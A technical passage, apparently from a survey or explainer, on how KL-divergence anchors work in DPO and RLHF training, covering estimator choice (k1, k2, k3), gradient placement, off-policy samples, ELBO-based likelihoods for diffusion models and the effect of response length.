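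In practice they add a penalty for violating the constraint, with a coefficient of 0.0002. With the product version in squared form, the penalty raises the distant policy's loss from 0.626 to 0.649, which is still below the reference's 0.693. Models of up to 13 billion parameters trained this way nevertheless beat standard DPO in their tests.

Cho and colleagues instead limit how much suppressing the rejected answer can lower the loss. They replace the policy's probability for that answer in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's. For a single pair, if the mixture is half and half and the loss never rises during training, the chosen answer's probability can't fall below half its reference value, which rules out the distant policy. In their small Qwen run, this method also kept the KL much lower than DPO did. But the new loss doesn't set a limit on drift, because the policy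 that minimizes it always gives the chosen answer, which in the example means 4.6 nats of divergence.

Neither approach controls how probability is spread among the other answers. A policy can hold the pair at 0.016 and 0.004, as the first constraint of Asadi and colleagues requires, and put the remaining 0.98 on the odd answer. Its divergence is then 6.8 nats. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, go somewhat further by penalizing differences between the two models' internal states. Those states determine the probabilities of every possible next token, including tokens that neither answer in the pair uses. They use internal states because they consider token probabilities a coarse guide to meaning. For example, "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" as text but far from "Good morning to you". But they too compute the penalty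 on the answers in the dataset, so it does not directly cover text that only the new policy would write.

It isn't clear that developers should always want to raise the probability of the chosen answers. Asadi and colleagues report that doing so did not always give the best model, and that the best results usually came from raising the probability of some answers that were not in the data. They leave open which answers those are.

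## How the divergence is estimated in training, and what the estimates miss

Unlike DPO, which needs only the probabilities of two existing responses, the KL penalty in RLHF requires an average over every response the policy might write. That average is infeasible to compute, so training software estimates the divergence from sampled responses and uses the estimate to update the model. An accurate estimate can still push the model in the wrong direction, so the penalty in the code may differ from the one in the objective.

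### Why training relies on samples

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{517}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the exact divergence has a term for each. The chain rule helps a little. It turns the divergence of a whole response into an expected sum of next-token divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

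where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Each inner term is a sum over the vocabulary, so a computer can evaluate it exactly, but only at positions that a sampled response has reached. Even this takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, point out that it means storing the full next-token distributions of both models at every position, with typically 130,000 to 260,000 entries each. Most projects keep only the two probabilities of the token that the policy actually produced.

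### Three estimators

For a sampled token, let $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the log-ratio of its two probabilities, and let $w = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ be the inverse ratio. An informal online note by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, popularized three estimators:

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\,\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 + \ell.$$

In the police-station example, we can treat the choice between a cheerful and a neutral continuation as a single token. The reference gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the policy gives each 50%, so the true divergence is 0.511 nats. If the policy produces the cheerful token, then $\ell = \ln 5 = 1.609$ and $w = 0.2$, so $k_3 = 0.2 - 1 + 1.609 = 0.809$.

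| | Cheerful token | Neutral token | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 | 1.10 |
| $k_2$ | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.734 | 0.56 |
| $k_3$ | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.511 | 0.30 |

The average of $k_1$ is the divergence by definition. The average of $w$ over the policy's own tokens is 1, so adding $w-1$ to $k_1$, which gives $k_3$, leaves the average unchanged. It also reduces the noise here, because $w$ is large when $\ell$ is low. The $k_2$ estimator is biased but fairly accurate when the two models are close. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that $k_3$ had a lower error than $k_1$ in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes. The error of $k_2$ was lower than that of $k_1$ with few samples but higher with many.

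The advantage of $k_3$ can disappear when the policy is much narrower than its reference. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the divergence of a narrow bell curve from a wide one, a case in which $k_3$ has infinite variance. Across four runs of 10,000 samples each, the $k_1$ averages all lay between 1.12 and 1.14, close to the true value of 1.134, while the $k_3$ averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

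A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the variance is finite, but a similar error can occur. Suppose the reference gives two tokens equal probability, and training has reduced the probability of one to one in a million. The true divergence is 0.693 nats. Almost every sample is the other token, for which $k_1$ is 0.693 but $k_3$ is only 0.193. The remaining 0.5 in the expected value of $k_3$ comes from the rare token, which has a $k_3$ of about 500,000 but is sampled on average once in a million draws. A developer who logs $k_3$ could therefore underestimate the drift of a policy that has lost much of its variety.

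### A correct value with the wrong gradient

To reduce the divergence, training needs its gradient. The divergence depends on the policy in two ways, since the policy determines both which responses come up and what their log-ratios are. For any estimate $\hat k$ of the divergence, the product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \hat k\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

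Projects add the estimate to either the reward or the loss. If they add it to the reward, the software subtracts $\beta\hat k$ from the response's score and treats it as a constant, which produces only the second term of the gradient. PPO-based RLHF usually works this way, with $k_1$ as the estimate. If they add it to the loss, the software differentiates $\hat k$ itself, which produces only the first term because automatic differentiation can't trace how a change in the policy would have changed the sample.

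With $k_1$, the second term is the whole gradient, so $k_1$ in the reward is correct. The first term is zero. The reference probability doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the derivative, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A project that puts $k_1$ in the loss can thus log a correct KL value, but the penalty does not pull the policy towards the reference on average and only adds noise. In the two-token example, suppose one logit sets the probability of the cheerful token. When both tokens are equally likely, a cheerful sample pushes that logit down by 0.5 and a neutral sample pushes it up by 0.5, whatever the reference is.

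The biased estimator $k_2$ does better. The derivative of $\frac12\ell^2$ is $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$, which has the right average, so using $k_2$ in the loss gives the same average gradient as using $k_1$ in the reward. With $k_3$ in the loss, the average is the gradient of the forward KL, at least for a single token. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses $k_3$ in the loss. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them relative to one another. Tang and Munos call the switch to forward KL a bug, since the average gradient comes entirely from the optional $w-1$ term, which was included to reduce noise.

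The next table gives the average pull back towards the reference on that logit, at two stages of drift.

| Estimator and placement | Policy 50% cheerful | Policy 90% cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| $k_1$ in the reward, or $k_2$ in the loss | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.15 | −0.40 |

The negative number means that $k_3$ in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. At 90% cheerful, $k_3$ is 1.3 for a cheerful token and 5.8 for a neutral one. Subtracting $k_3$ therefore lowers the reward more for the neutral token, although the policy already produces it far less often than the reference does. In this example, the sign changes once the cheerful share passes about 73%.

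### A weaker anchor for rare behaviours

The switch to forward KL matters most for rare behaviours. With $k_1$ in the reward, the pull toward the reference grows with a response's log-ratio, whereas with $k_3$ in the loss it is $1-w$, which never exceeds 1. Liu and colleagues note that this weakens the restraint wherever the policy's probability is far above the reference's.

Tang and Munos give the exact optimum for a forward-KL penalty, $\pi^*(y) = \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference shows a failure once in 100,000 times, the failure depends on a single token, and the reward mistakenly gives it a bonus. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two optimal policies show the failure at these rates:

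| Bonus for the failure | Reverse KL ($k_1$ in the reward) | Forward KL ($k_3$ in the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.69 | 1% | 86% |
| 2 | 99.98% | 95% |

Once the bonus exceeds $\beta$, the forward-KL penalty does little to prevent the failure, however rare it was initially. In the last row, where the bonus is very large, the policy still gives the ordinary answer 5% of the time, because forward KL strongly penalizes dropping responses the reference often gives. The rows show optimal policies, and the results of actual training may differ. Training can't reinforce a failure that never appears in its samples, and GRPO also rescales rewards, which changes the size of the bonus.

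Tang and Munos suggest that the choice between forward and reverse KL makes little practical difference at low divergence, where the two nearly agree. That holds when the drift consists of small changes to many probabilities. For a policy that only raises the probability of a failure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, both divergences are small, but the reverse KL (0.059 nats) is about six times the forward KL (0.010 nats).

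### What the configurations did in training runs

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. With $k_1$ in the loss, the model gained the least reward for a given divergence at every $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. In a second experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing its KL divergence from the larger model. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, but $k_3$ in the loss made little progress.

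Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO and a strong penalty, $\beta = 0.5$. With $k_1$ in the loss, the smaller model's training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those without a penalty. The larger model at first followed the unpenalized run, then suddenly drifted further from its reference than that run did. The larger model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.0 before training to 41.4 without a penalty and 41.8 with $k_1$, which also suggests that $k_1$ did not restrain it. With $k_2$ and $k_3$ in the loss, the score rose only to 29.6 and 31.4, so those penalties did limit how much the model changed. The $k_2$ version stayed closer to the reference than the $k_3$ version.

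Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. They tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions, at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
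| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Complete or partial collapse at every $\beta$ |

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 1 and stable at 0.05, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of the Qwen run at 0.1. Shah and colleagues think the zero-average term destabilized training by adding noise. They attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to the high bias and variance of the resulting gradient. The wrong sign in the two-token example may be part of the reason, though they don't test this.

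They then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's accuracy was 6% higher (relative) on mathematics and 19% higher on the sciences with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss. Llama's was 16% and 4% higher. Accuracy fell for both configurations as $\beta$ rose. When Shah and colleagues put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, it also outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone.

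Better accuracy on new subjects does not necessarily mean less drift. In the Qwen runs, using $k_3$ in the loss kept the forward KL from the reference lower than using $k_1$ in the reward, as expected from a forward-KL penalty. Using $k_1$ in the reward produced a less varied policy. Shah and colleagues say that neither the forward KL nor the policy's variety explains the difference in accuracy.

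### How an early token affects later divergence

A loss that penalizes each token separately can miss part of the gradient even if each token's own gradient is correct. For example, a policy might open replies with "Sure" and "Sorry" as often as its reference does, and continue like the reference after "Sorry", but diverge by 3 nats over the rest of the reply after "Sure". The token-by-token loss penalizes the later tokens but does not affect the choice of opening. The true penalty also discourages "Sure" because it leads to the 3 nats of divergence, which amount to a penalty of 0.3 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$.

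In the full gradient, the weight on token $t$ is therefore the sum of the log-ratios from $t$ to the end of the response:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

A correct token-level loss keeps only $\ell_t$ from the inner sum. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, using the full sum reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss. Putting $k_1$ in the reward includes the later terms automatically, because every token is credited with the whole response's score.

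GRPO makes this harder because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct and score 1, and their log-ratios are 1, 2, 3 and 4 nats. Without a penalty, the responses tie and the group contributes nothing to the update. If the software subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio before it normalizes, the four normalized scores become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive $\beta$. Because $\beta$ cancels, even a tiny penalty affects the update as much as a full-sized reward would.

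Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that subtracting a penalty before normalizing the rewards changes the objective. They instead add the sum of later log-ratios after normalization. On mathematics problems, models trained this way drifted less and kept more varied outputs than models trained with the usual penalties in the loss.

Zhang and Ba disagree that the full gradient is the better choice for long chains of reasoning. They argue that when the rewards are reliable, it isn't useful to penalize each token for everything that follows. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 34.8% with a token-level penalty and 10.6% with WARP, an earlier method that uses a whole-response penalty. Both used a reference that slowly follows the policy, but WARP is a complete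 method, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. Zhang and Ba also found that forward KL gave higher accuracy than reverse KL unless they added a term to keep the policy varied. The gradient that best implements the stated anchor therefore doesn't always produce the most capable model.

### Samples from an older policy

All of these results assume that the samples come from the current policy, but they often come from an earlier one. PPO may take several gradient steps on each batch, and large training systems keep generating text while the model updates. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) adds that the software that generates responses often assigns slightly different probabilities than the training software, even with identical parameters.

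If the sampling policy is $\mu$, the average of $k_1$ is no longer the divergence of the current policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The average of $k_1$ over old samples can be negative. Suppose the samples in the two-token example come from the start of training, when the policy still matched its reference, and the current policy has moved to an even split. The true divergence is 0.511 nats, but the average of $k_1$ over the old samples is −0.368. The average of $k_3$ is 0.27, which looks plausible but is about half the true value.

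Old samples also make the average gradient of $k_1$ in the loss nonzero, so the term lowers the probability of whatever the older policy tended to write. If the older policy was closer to the reference, the term pushes the current policy away from the reference. Shah and colleagues found that both $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward became more unstable with older samples.

The standard correction multiplies each sample by its importance weight, $\pi/\mu$. In the example, weights of 5 and 0.56 restore the average of 0.511. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit these weights, whereas PPO applies them to a penalty in the reward because it weights all rewards. But the exact correction becomes very noisy for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens is just 1% more probable under the new policy, the weight of the whole response is about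 21,000. Projects therefore clip the weights or apply them token by token, which brings back some bias.

Shah and colleagues tested all four configurations with samples from an older version of the policy. With such samples, none of the four gives a correct gradient for the whole response. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on number puzzles with $\beta = 0.005$. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, but unstable with the other two configurations and with no penalty. So a weak penalty can stabilize training even when it is estimated imperfectly.

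Zhang avoids importance weights by penalizing divergence from the policy that generated the samples, with no separate reference model. Like PPO's clipping, this does not limit total drift from the starting model.

### What a batch of samples leaves out

Liu and colleagues updated their model on 256 responses at a time, eight for each of 32 prompts. If a policy shows some behaviour once in 1,000 responses, a batch of this size has a $0.999^{256}$, or about 77%, chance of containing no example of it. If a behaviour occurs once in 100 responses to a particular prompt, there is a 92% chance that none of the eight responses to that prompt will show it.

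Suppose tuning has raised the probability of a failure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and changed nothing else. The divergence is 0.0036 nats. A batch of 256 responses gives a $k_1$ estimate of −0.001 if it contains no failures and 0.017 if it contains one. No single batch gives an estimate close to the true value, but the average over many batches is close. Real policies also change in other ways, which adds noise. If the log-ratios of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the estimate from 256 responses has a standard error of 0.06, about 17 times the divergence due to the failure.

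The reward also acts only on sampled responses, so it can't penalize a failure that isn't sampled. When a failure is sampled, $k_1$ in the reward subtracts $4.6\beta$ from its score, and averaged over many batches, this pulls the policy toward the reference by the right amount. Two hundred batches contain 51,200 responses, about 51 of them failures. The estimate is therefore less misleading as a training signal than as a measurement of the policy.

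A more serious gap arises when a behaviour spreads without being sampled, which can happen through shared parameters, as in the DPO experiments of Razin and colleagues. The penalty doesn't act directly on the behaviour until the policy produces it. A developer needs about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. Methods built to estimate rare failure rates can work with fewer.

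Computing the exact next-token divergence recovers some of what sampling misses. If a failure depends on one token, such as the operator in an insecure line of code, the exact divergence at that position includes the rare token whether or not the policy samples it, so a single response that reaches the position gives the full 0.0036 nats. But if the failure needs an unusual opening first, sampled responses will seldom reach that position.

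Zhang and Ba reduce memory use by computing the divergence exactly on the 32 most likely tokens and estimating the rest from one additional sampled token. They prove that the estimator's value and gradient are both correct on average at each position. Leaving out the sampled token lowered average accuracy only from 42.3% to 42.2%, which is a reasonable case for leaving it out if accuracy is the goal. But without it, tokens outside the top 32 no longer enter the penalty directly, and accuracy on common questions is weak evidence about rare behaviour.

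### When the likelihoods are estimates too

For models that write from left to right, the software can compute the exact probability of any response it has sampled. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and it can produce the same response in a great many orders. Adding up the probabilities of all these orders is infeasible, so the exact log-ratios in the DPO loss are unavailable.

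Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, use an ELBO instead. They choose a random share $t$ of the response's tokens to hide, draw a random mask $m$ that hides them, and score how well the model predicts the hidden tokens. The average of this score, $v_\pi$, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,m}\big[v_\pi(y,t,m\mid x)\big] \le \log\pi(y\mid x).$$

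Diffusion-DPO (2023) had already replaced log-likelihoods with ELBOs in the DPO loss for image generators. In the version for language, DPO compares the two responses through the score

$$s = \beta\big[\mathcal{B}_{\pi}(y_w) - \mathcal{B}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[\mathcal{B}_{\pi}(y_l) - \mathcal{B}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y_l)\big].$$

Each $\mathcal{B}$ is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true log-ratio. Suppose a response has a log-likelihood of −100 and an ELBO of −104 under the policy, and a log-likelihood of −101 and an ELBO of −102 under the reference. The true log-ratio is +1, meaning the response is more likely under the policy, but the difference between the ELBOs is −2.

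If training raises the ELBO of the chosen response far enough, the likelihood must rise too, because it can't be below its bound. But lowering the ELBO of the rejected response can loosen the bound without making the response less likely. Zhu and colleagues consider the gap between the bound and the likelihood negligible for a well-trained model, citing earlier work on diffusion models, and argue that the symmetry of the DPO loss reduces its effect further. This is plausible at the start of preference tuning but less certain later, since DPO makes the model worse at predicting the rejected responses and nothing in the loss keeps the bounds tight.

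The second problem is noise, because the software can't average over every mask and estimates each ELBO from a few. The estimated score $\hat s$ is right on average, but the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat s)$ is convex, so noise in the score raises the average loss. If the true score is 0 and the estimates are +2 or −2 with equal chance, the average loss is 1.127 instead of 0.693.

Noise in the estimates can also make training updates too strong. At a true score of 2, DPO's weight for the pair, $1-\sigma(s)$, should be 0.12. If the estimated score is 0 or 4 with equal chance, the average weight is 0.26. A pair that the model already separates well then keeps pulling the model away from the reference, on average at more than twice the proper strength.

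Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of $\hat s$. They reduce this noise by drawing more masks, using a different masking share for each mask, and applying the same masks to the policy and the reference. When a shared mask happens to hide difficult words, it lowers both ELBOs, and the effect largely cancels in the difference.

| Masks per ELBO | Same masks for both models | Variance of the score | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
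|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 |
| 4, all at one masking share | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 |
| 4, at different shares | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 |
| 4, at different shares | No | 2,184 | 82.0 | 47.0 |
| 8, at different shares | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 |

Sharing masks reduces the variance about a thousandfold without extra computation. When masks aren't shared, the score has a standard deviation of 47, enough to hide almost any real preference. The model trained this way still did fairly well and had the highest score of all on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to how accurately the loss measures log-ratios. Even the best setting leaves a standard deviation of 1, enough to turn a 50% preference into a 73% one.

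Zhu and colleagues used eight masks to train the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs. The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, scored 83.3 on GSM8K, up from 78.6, 52.4 on HumanEval, up from 49.4, and 14.3 on Arena-Hard, up from 10.0. Using eight masks multiplied the compute for preference tuning by about eight, but the total was still less than 0.5% of the compute for pretraining. These results show that the method improves the model, but they don't measure how far the model moved from its reference.

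Zhu and colleagues suggest using the same techniques for the KL penalty in RLHF, replacing each sampled log-ratio with a difference of ELBOs. On average, this would give the true divergence plus the reference's gap between log-likelihood and ELBO, minus the policy's gap. If tuning widened the policy's gap, the policy would appear closer to its reference than it was.

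## How response length and tokenization change what the anchor measures

The divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so the same drift per token produces a larger total in a longer response. A policy that drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token diverges by 2 nats over a 200-token answer and by 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

The bounds on rare behaviour depend on the total divergence over a response. A divergence of 2 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference produces it in 14% of responses, and 100 nats is enough if the reference produces it once in $10^{43}$ responses. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed come to 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000. If responses grow longer during training, the total can rise substantially even while the training log shows a steady 0.01 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues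 held the total fixed instead, and their teacher was no less silent when the allowance per token was halved.

### Summing and averaging

Training software has to combine the per-token values into one number, and the methods for doing this give results that differ by orders of magnitude. verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, offers several of these methods. Suppose a batch contains a 200-token response with 0.01 nats per token and an 1,800-token response with 0.03.

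| How the software combines the tokens | Result | Penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ | Share from the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum within each response, then average over responses | 28 | 2.8 | 96% |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 0.028 | 0.0028 | 96% |
| Average within each response, then over responses | 0.02 | 0.002 | 75% |

The effect of dividing the KL penalty by response length depends on whether the reward is divided too. In the usual RLHF setup, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward model's score is added at the end of the response and the KL penalty is spread over the tokens, which together give the full sequence-level objective. At the exact optimum of that objective with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 shifts the log-odds between two responses by 10 nats, whether they have 200 tokens or 10,000. If the software divided the penalty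 by length but left the reward whole, the same gap between two 200-token responses would shift the log-odds by 2,000 nats, so the penalty would not restrain the policy in practice.

GRPO's objective, as given in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), multiplies both the reward term and the penalty by $1/L$ for a response of $L$ tokens, so the factor doesn't change the balance between them. But it gives each token in a 1,800-token response a ninth of the weight of a token in a 200-token response. DAPO, a variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token counts equally.

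A summed penalty in the reward tends to favour shorter responses during training. If drift in tone or vocabulary adds 0.01 nats of divergence at every token, then at $\beta = 0.1$ a 10,000-token response loses 10 units of reward and a 200-token response loses 0.2. This pressure vanishes at the exact optimum, where two responses with equal reward before the penalty keep the relative odds they had under the reference, whatever their lengths. Using the per-token average in the reward instead creates an incentive for longer responses. A 50-token answer that diverges by 5 nats averages 0.1 per token. Adding 450 tokens on which the policy matches the reference lowers the average to 0.01, although the total is still 5.

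When the penalty is in the loss, length matters mainly because it changes how much weight each token gets. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO's averaging gives more weight per token to short correct answers, which pushes correct answers to be shorter. It also puts less pressure on each token of a wrong answer when the answer is long. The paper describes the overall effect as modest in GRPO because these two tendencies roughly balance. But in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained with this averaging gave wrong answers that were much longer than its correct ones. The anchor acts most weakly on each token of those long wrong answers.

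Summing also makes the anchor penalize changes in wording more than changes in decisions. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a chain of reasoning into attempts at a problem, each hundreds of tokens long, and the decisions between them about whether to accept the result or try again. If every token drifts equally, an attempt contributes hundreds of times as much to the total as a decision. Drift of 0.01 nats per token over a 500-token attempt adds 5 nats, whereas raising the chance of a retry from 10% to 50% adds only 0.51. Whether the model refuses a request can likewise depend on a single early token, whose drift may be a very small part of the total in a long response.

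### How length enters the DPO margin

DPO has the same sum inside its loss. The quantity $\rho$ that the loss depends on is

$$\rho = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \ell^w_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \ell^l_t,$$

where $\ell^w_t$ and $\ell^l_t$ are the log-ratios of individual tokens, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose every token in both answers has a log-ratio of 0.02. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, $\rho$ is 4, although the policy favours neither answer token for token.

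Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO overestimates the reward margin when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. That is right if the log-ratios are positive. But DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, and then a longer chosen answer reduces the margin. With a log-ratio of −0.02 per token, for example, a 200-token chosen answer would get a summed log-ratio $\rho$ of −4. They also argue that overestimated margins have more influence on training. A longer answer does contribute more terms to the gradient, but a larger margin reduces the weight of the whole pair, which counteracts this effect.

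A change in the policy's stopping probability shows more directly how the loss can reward length. Suppose the reference ends its answer with a probability of 1 in 80 after each token, and the policy halves that to 1 in 160. Each token that continues the answer becomes slightly more probable, which adds 0.0063 to the answer's log-ratio. The stop becomes half as probable, but it occurs once in each answer, so its effect cancels when one answer's log-ratio is subtracted from the other's. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, $\rho$ rises by 0.63 even if the policy has learned nothing about the content.

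The length difference in real data is much smaller. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) report average lengths of 79.6 tokens for preferred answers and 75.7 for rejected ones in a standard dialogue dataset. Yet when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on this dataset and on a summarization dataset, its answers became about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

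A rough calculation suggests that, with a weak anchor, even a 3.9-token difference in length could make the model's answers much longer. Suppose training can change only the stopping probability, and the lengths of the two answers vary independently, each with the spread of about 74 tokens that Park and colleagues report. Under the quadratic expansion of the DPO loss from earlier, expected loss is lowest at an average length of about 180 tokens when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 90 when $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the model would never stop, so the calculation is too crude to predict actual lengths.

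Park and colleagues also measured how well length predicted the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times a response's total log-ratio. Length explained little or none of the variance on answers from the dataset, but 30–46% on answers that the trained policy wrote itself. They attribute this to exploitation of length outside the training data, but some of the correlation comes from summing the log-ratio over tokens. When the policy samples the tokens, the expected log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Longer samples therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards under any policy that has drifted throughout its responses.

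### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues add a cost of $\alpha$ per token to the RLHF objective and repeat the derivation of DPO. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer and $\alpha = 0.01$, the new term is 0.5. The length difference alone then gives the chosen answer a 62% probability of being preferred, so making that answer more probable under the policy reduces the loss by less than it would without the term. When the chosen answer is shorter, the term is negative and the same change reduces the loss by more.

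With this correction, models trained at low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those from uncorrected models at $\beta = 0.5$. GPT-4 preferred the corrected models' answers more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, but these models had higher KL divergence from the reference. Policies with answers of similar length can therefore drift by quite different amounts, and Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL overall.

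In a longer dialogue run at $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL kept rising. After two epochs, the corrected model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL. If that KL is summed over tokens, as in the objective, the divergence per token was only about a fifth lower, and most of the reduction in KL came from shorter answers.

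Lu and colleagues instead change the sum. Their method, SamPO, randomly draws as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, then compares the two sums. In the example with 300 and 100 tokens, both sums are 2 and the margin is zero. On average, the margin equals the difference between the two per-token means multiplied by the shorter length, so SamPO is a noisy form of averaging. Lu and colleagues prefer it to direct averaging because averaging removes the variation among tokens.

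One test of whether length distorts training used two sets of 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The chosen answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. A 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model trained with DPO averaged 51.0% on five benchmarks after the first set and 40.6% after the second, with its score for following precise instructions falling to 6% after the second. Training on the same pairs with SamPO gave averages of 50.8% and 49.7%, which is good evidence that the DPO loss, and not only the data, caused much of the collapse.

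They then compared methods on the full dataset. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to judge open-ended answers and statistically corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long ones.

| Method | Tulu 2 13B: win rate | Tokens | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning with the method | 10.0% | 262 | 22.9% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 | 23.2% | 422 |
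| DPO with Park and colleagues' length term | 13.4% | 250 | 27.4% | 377 |
| DPO with averaging | 14.5% | 283 | – | – |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 | 32.0% | 375 |

SamPO did not always shorten answers. With the Pythia model, it cut dialogue answers from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened summaries from 54 to 70, and its win rate was higher than DPO's on both. SimPO, which uses average log-probabilities and no reference policy, made dialogue answers too short, with an average of 15 tokens. In one case it answered "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to provide links.

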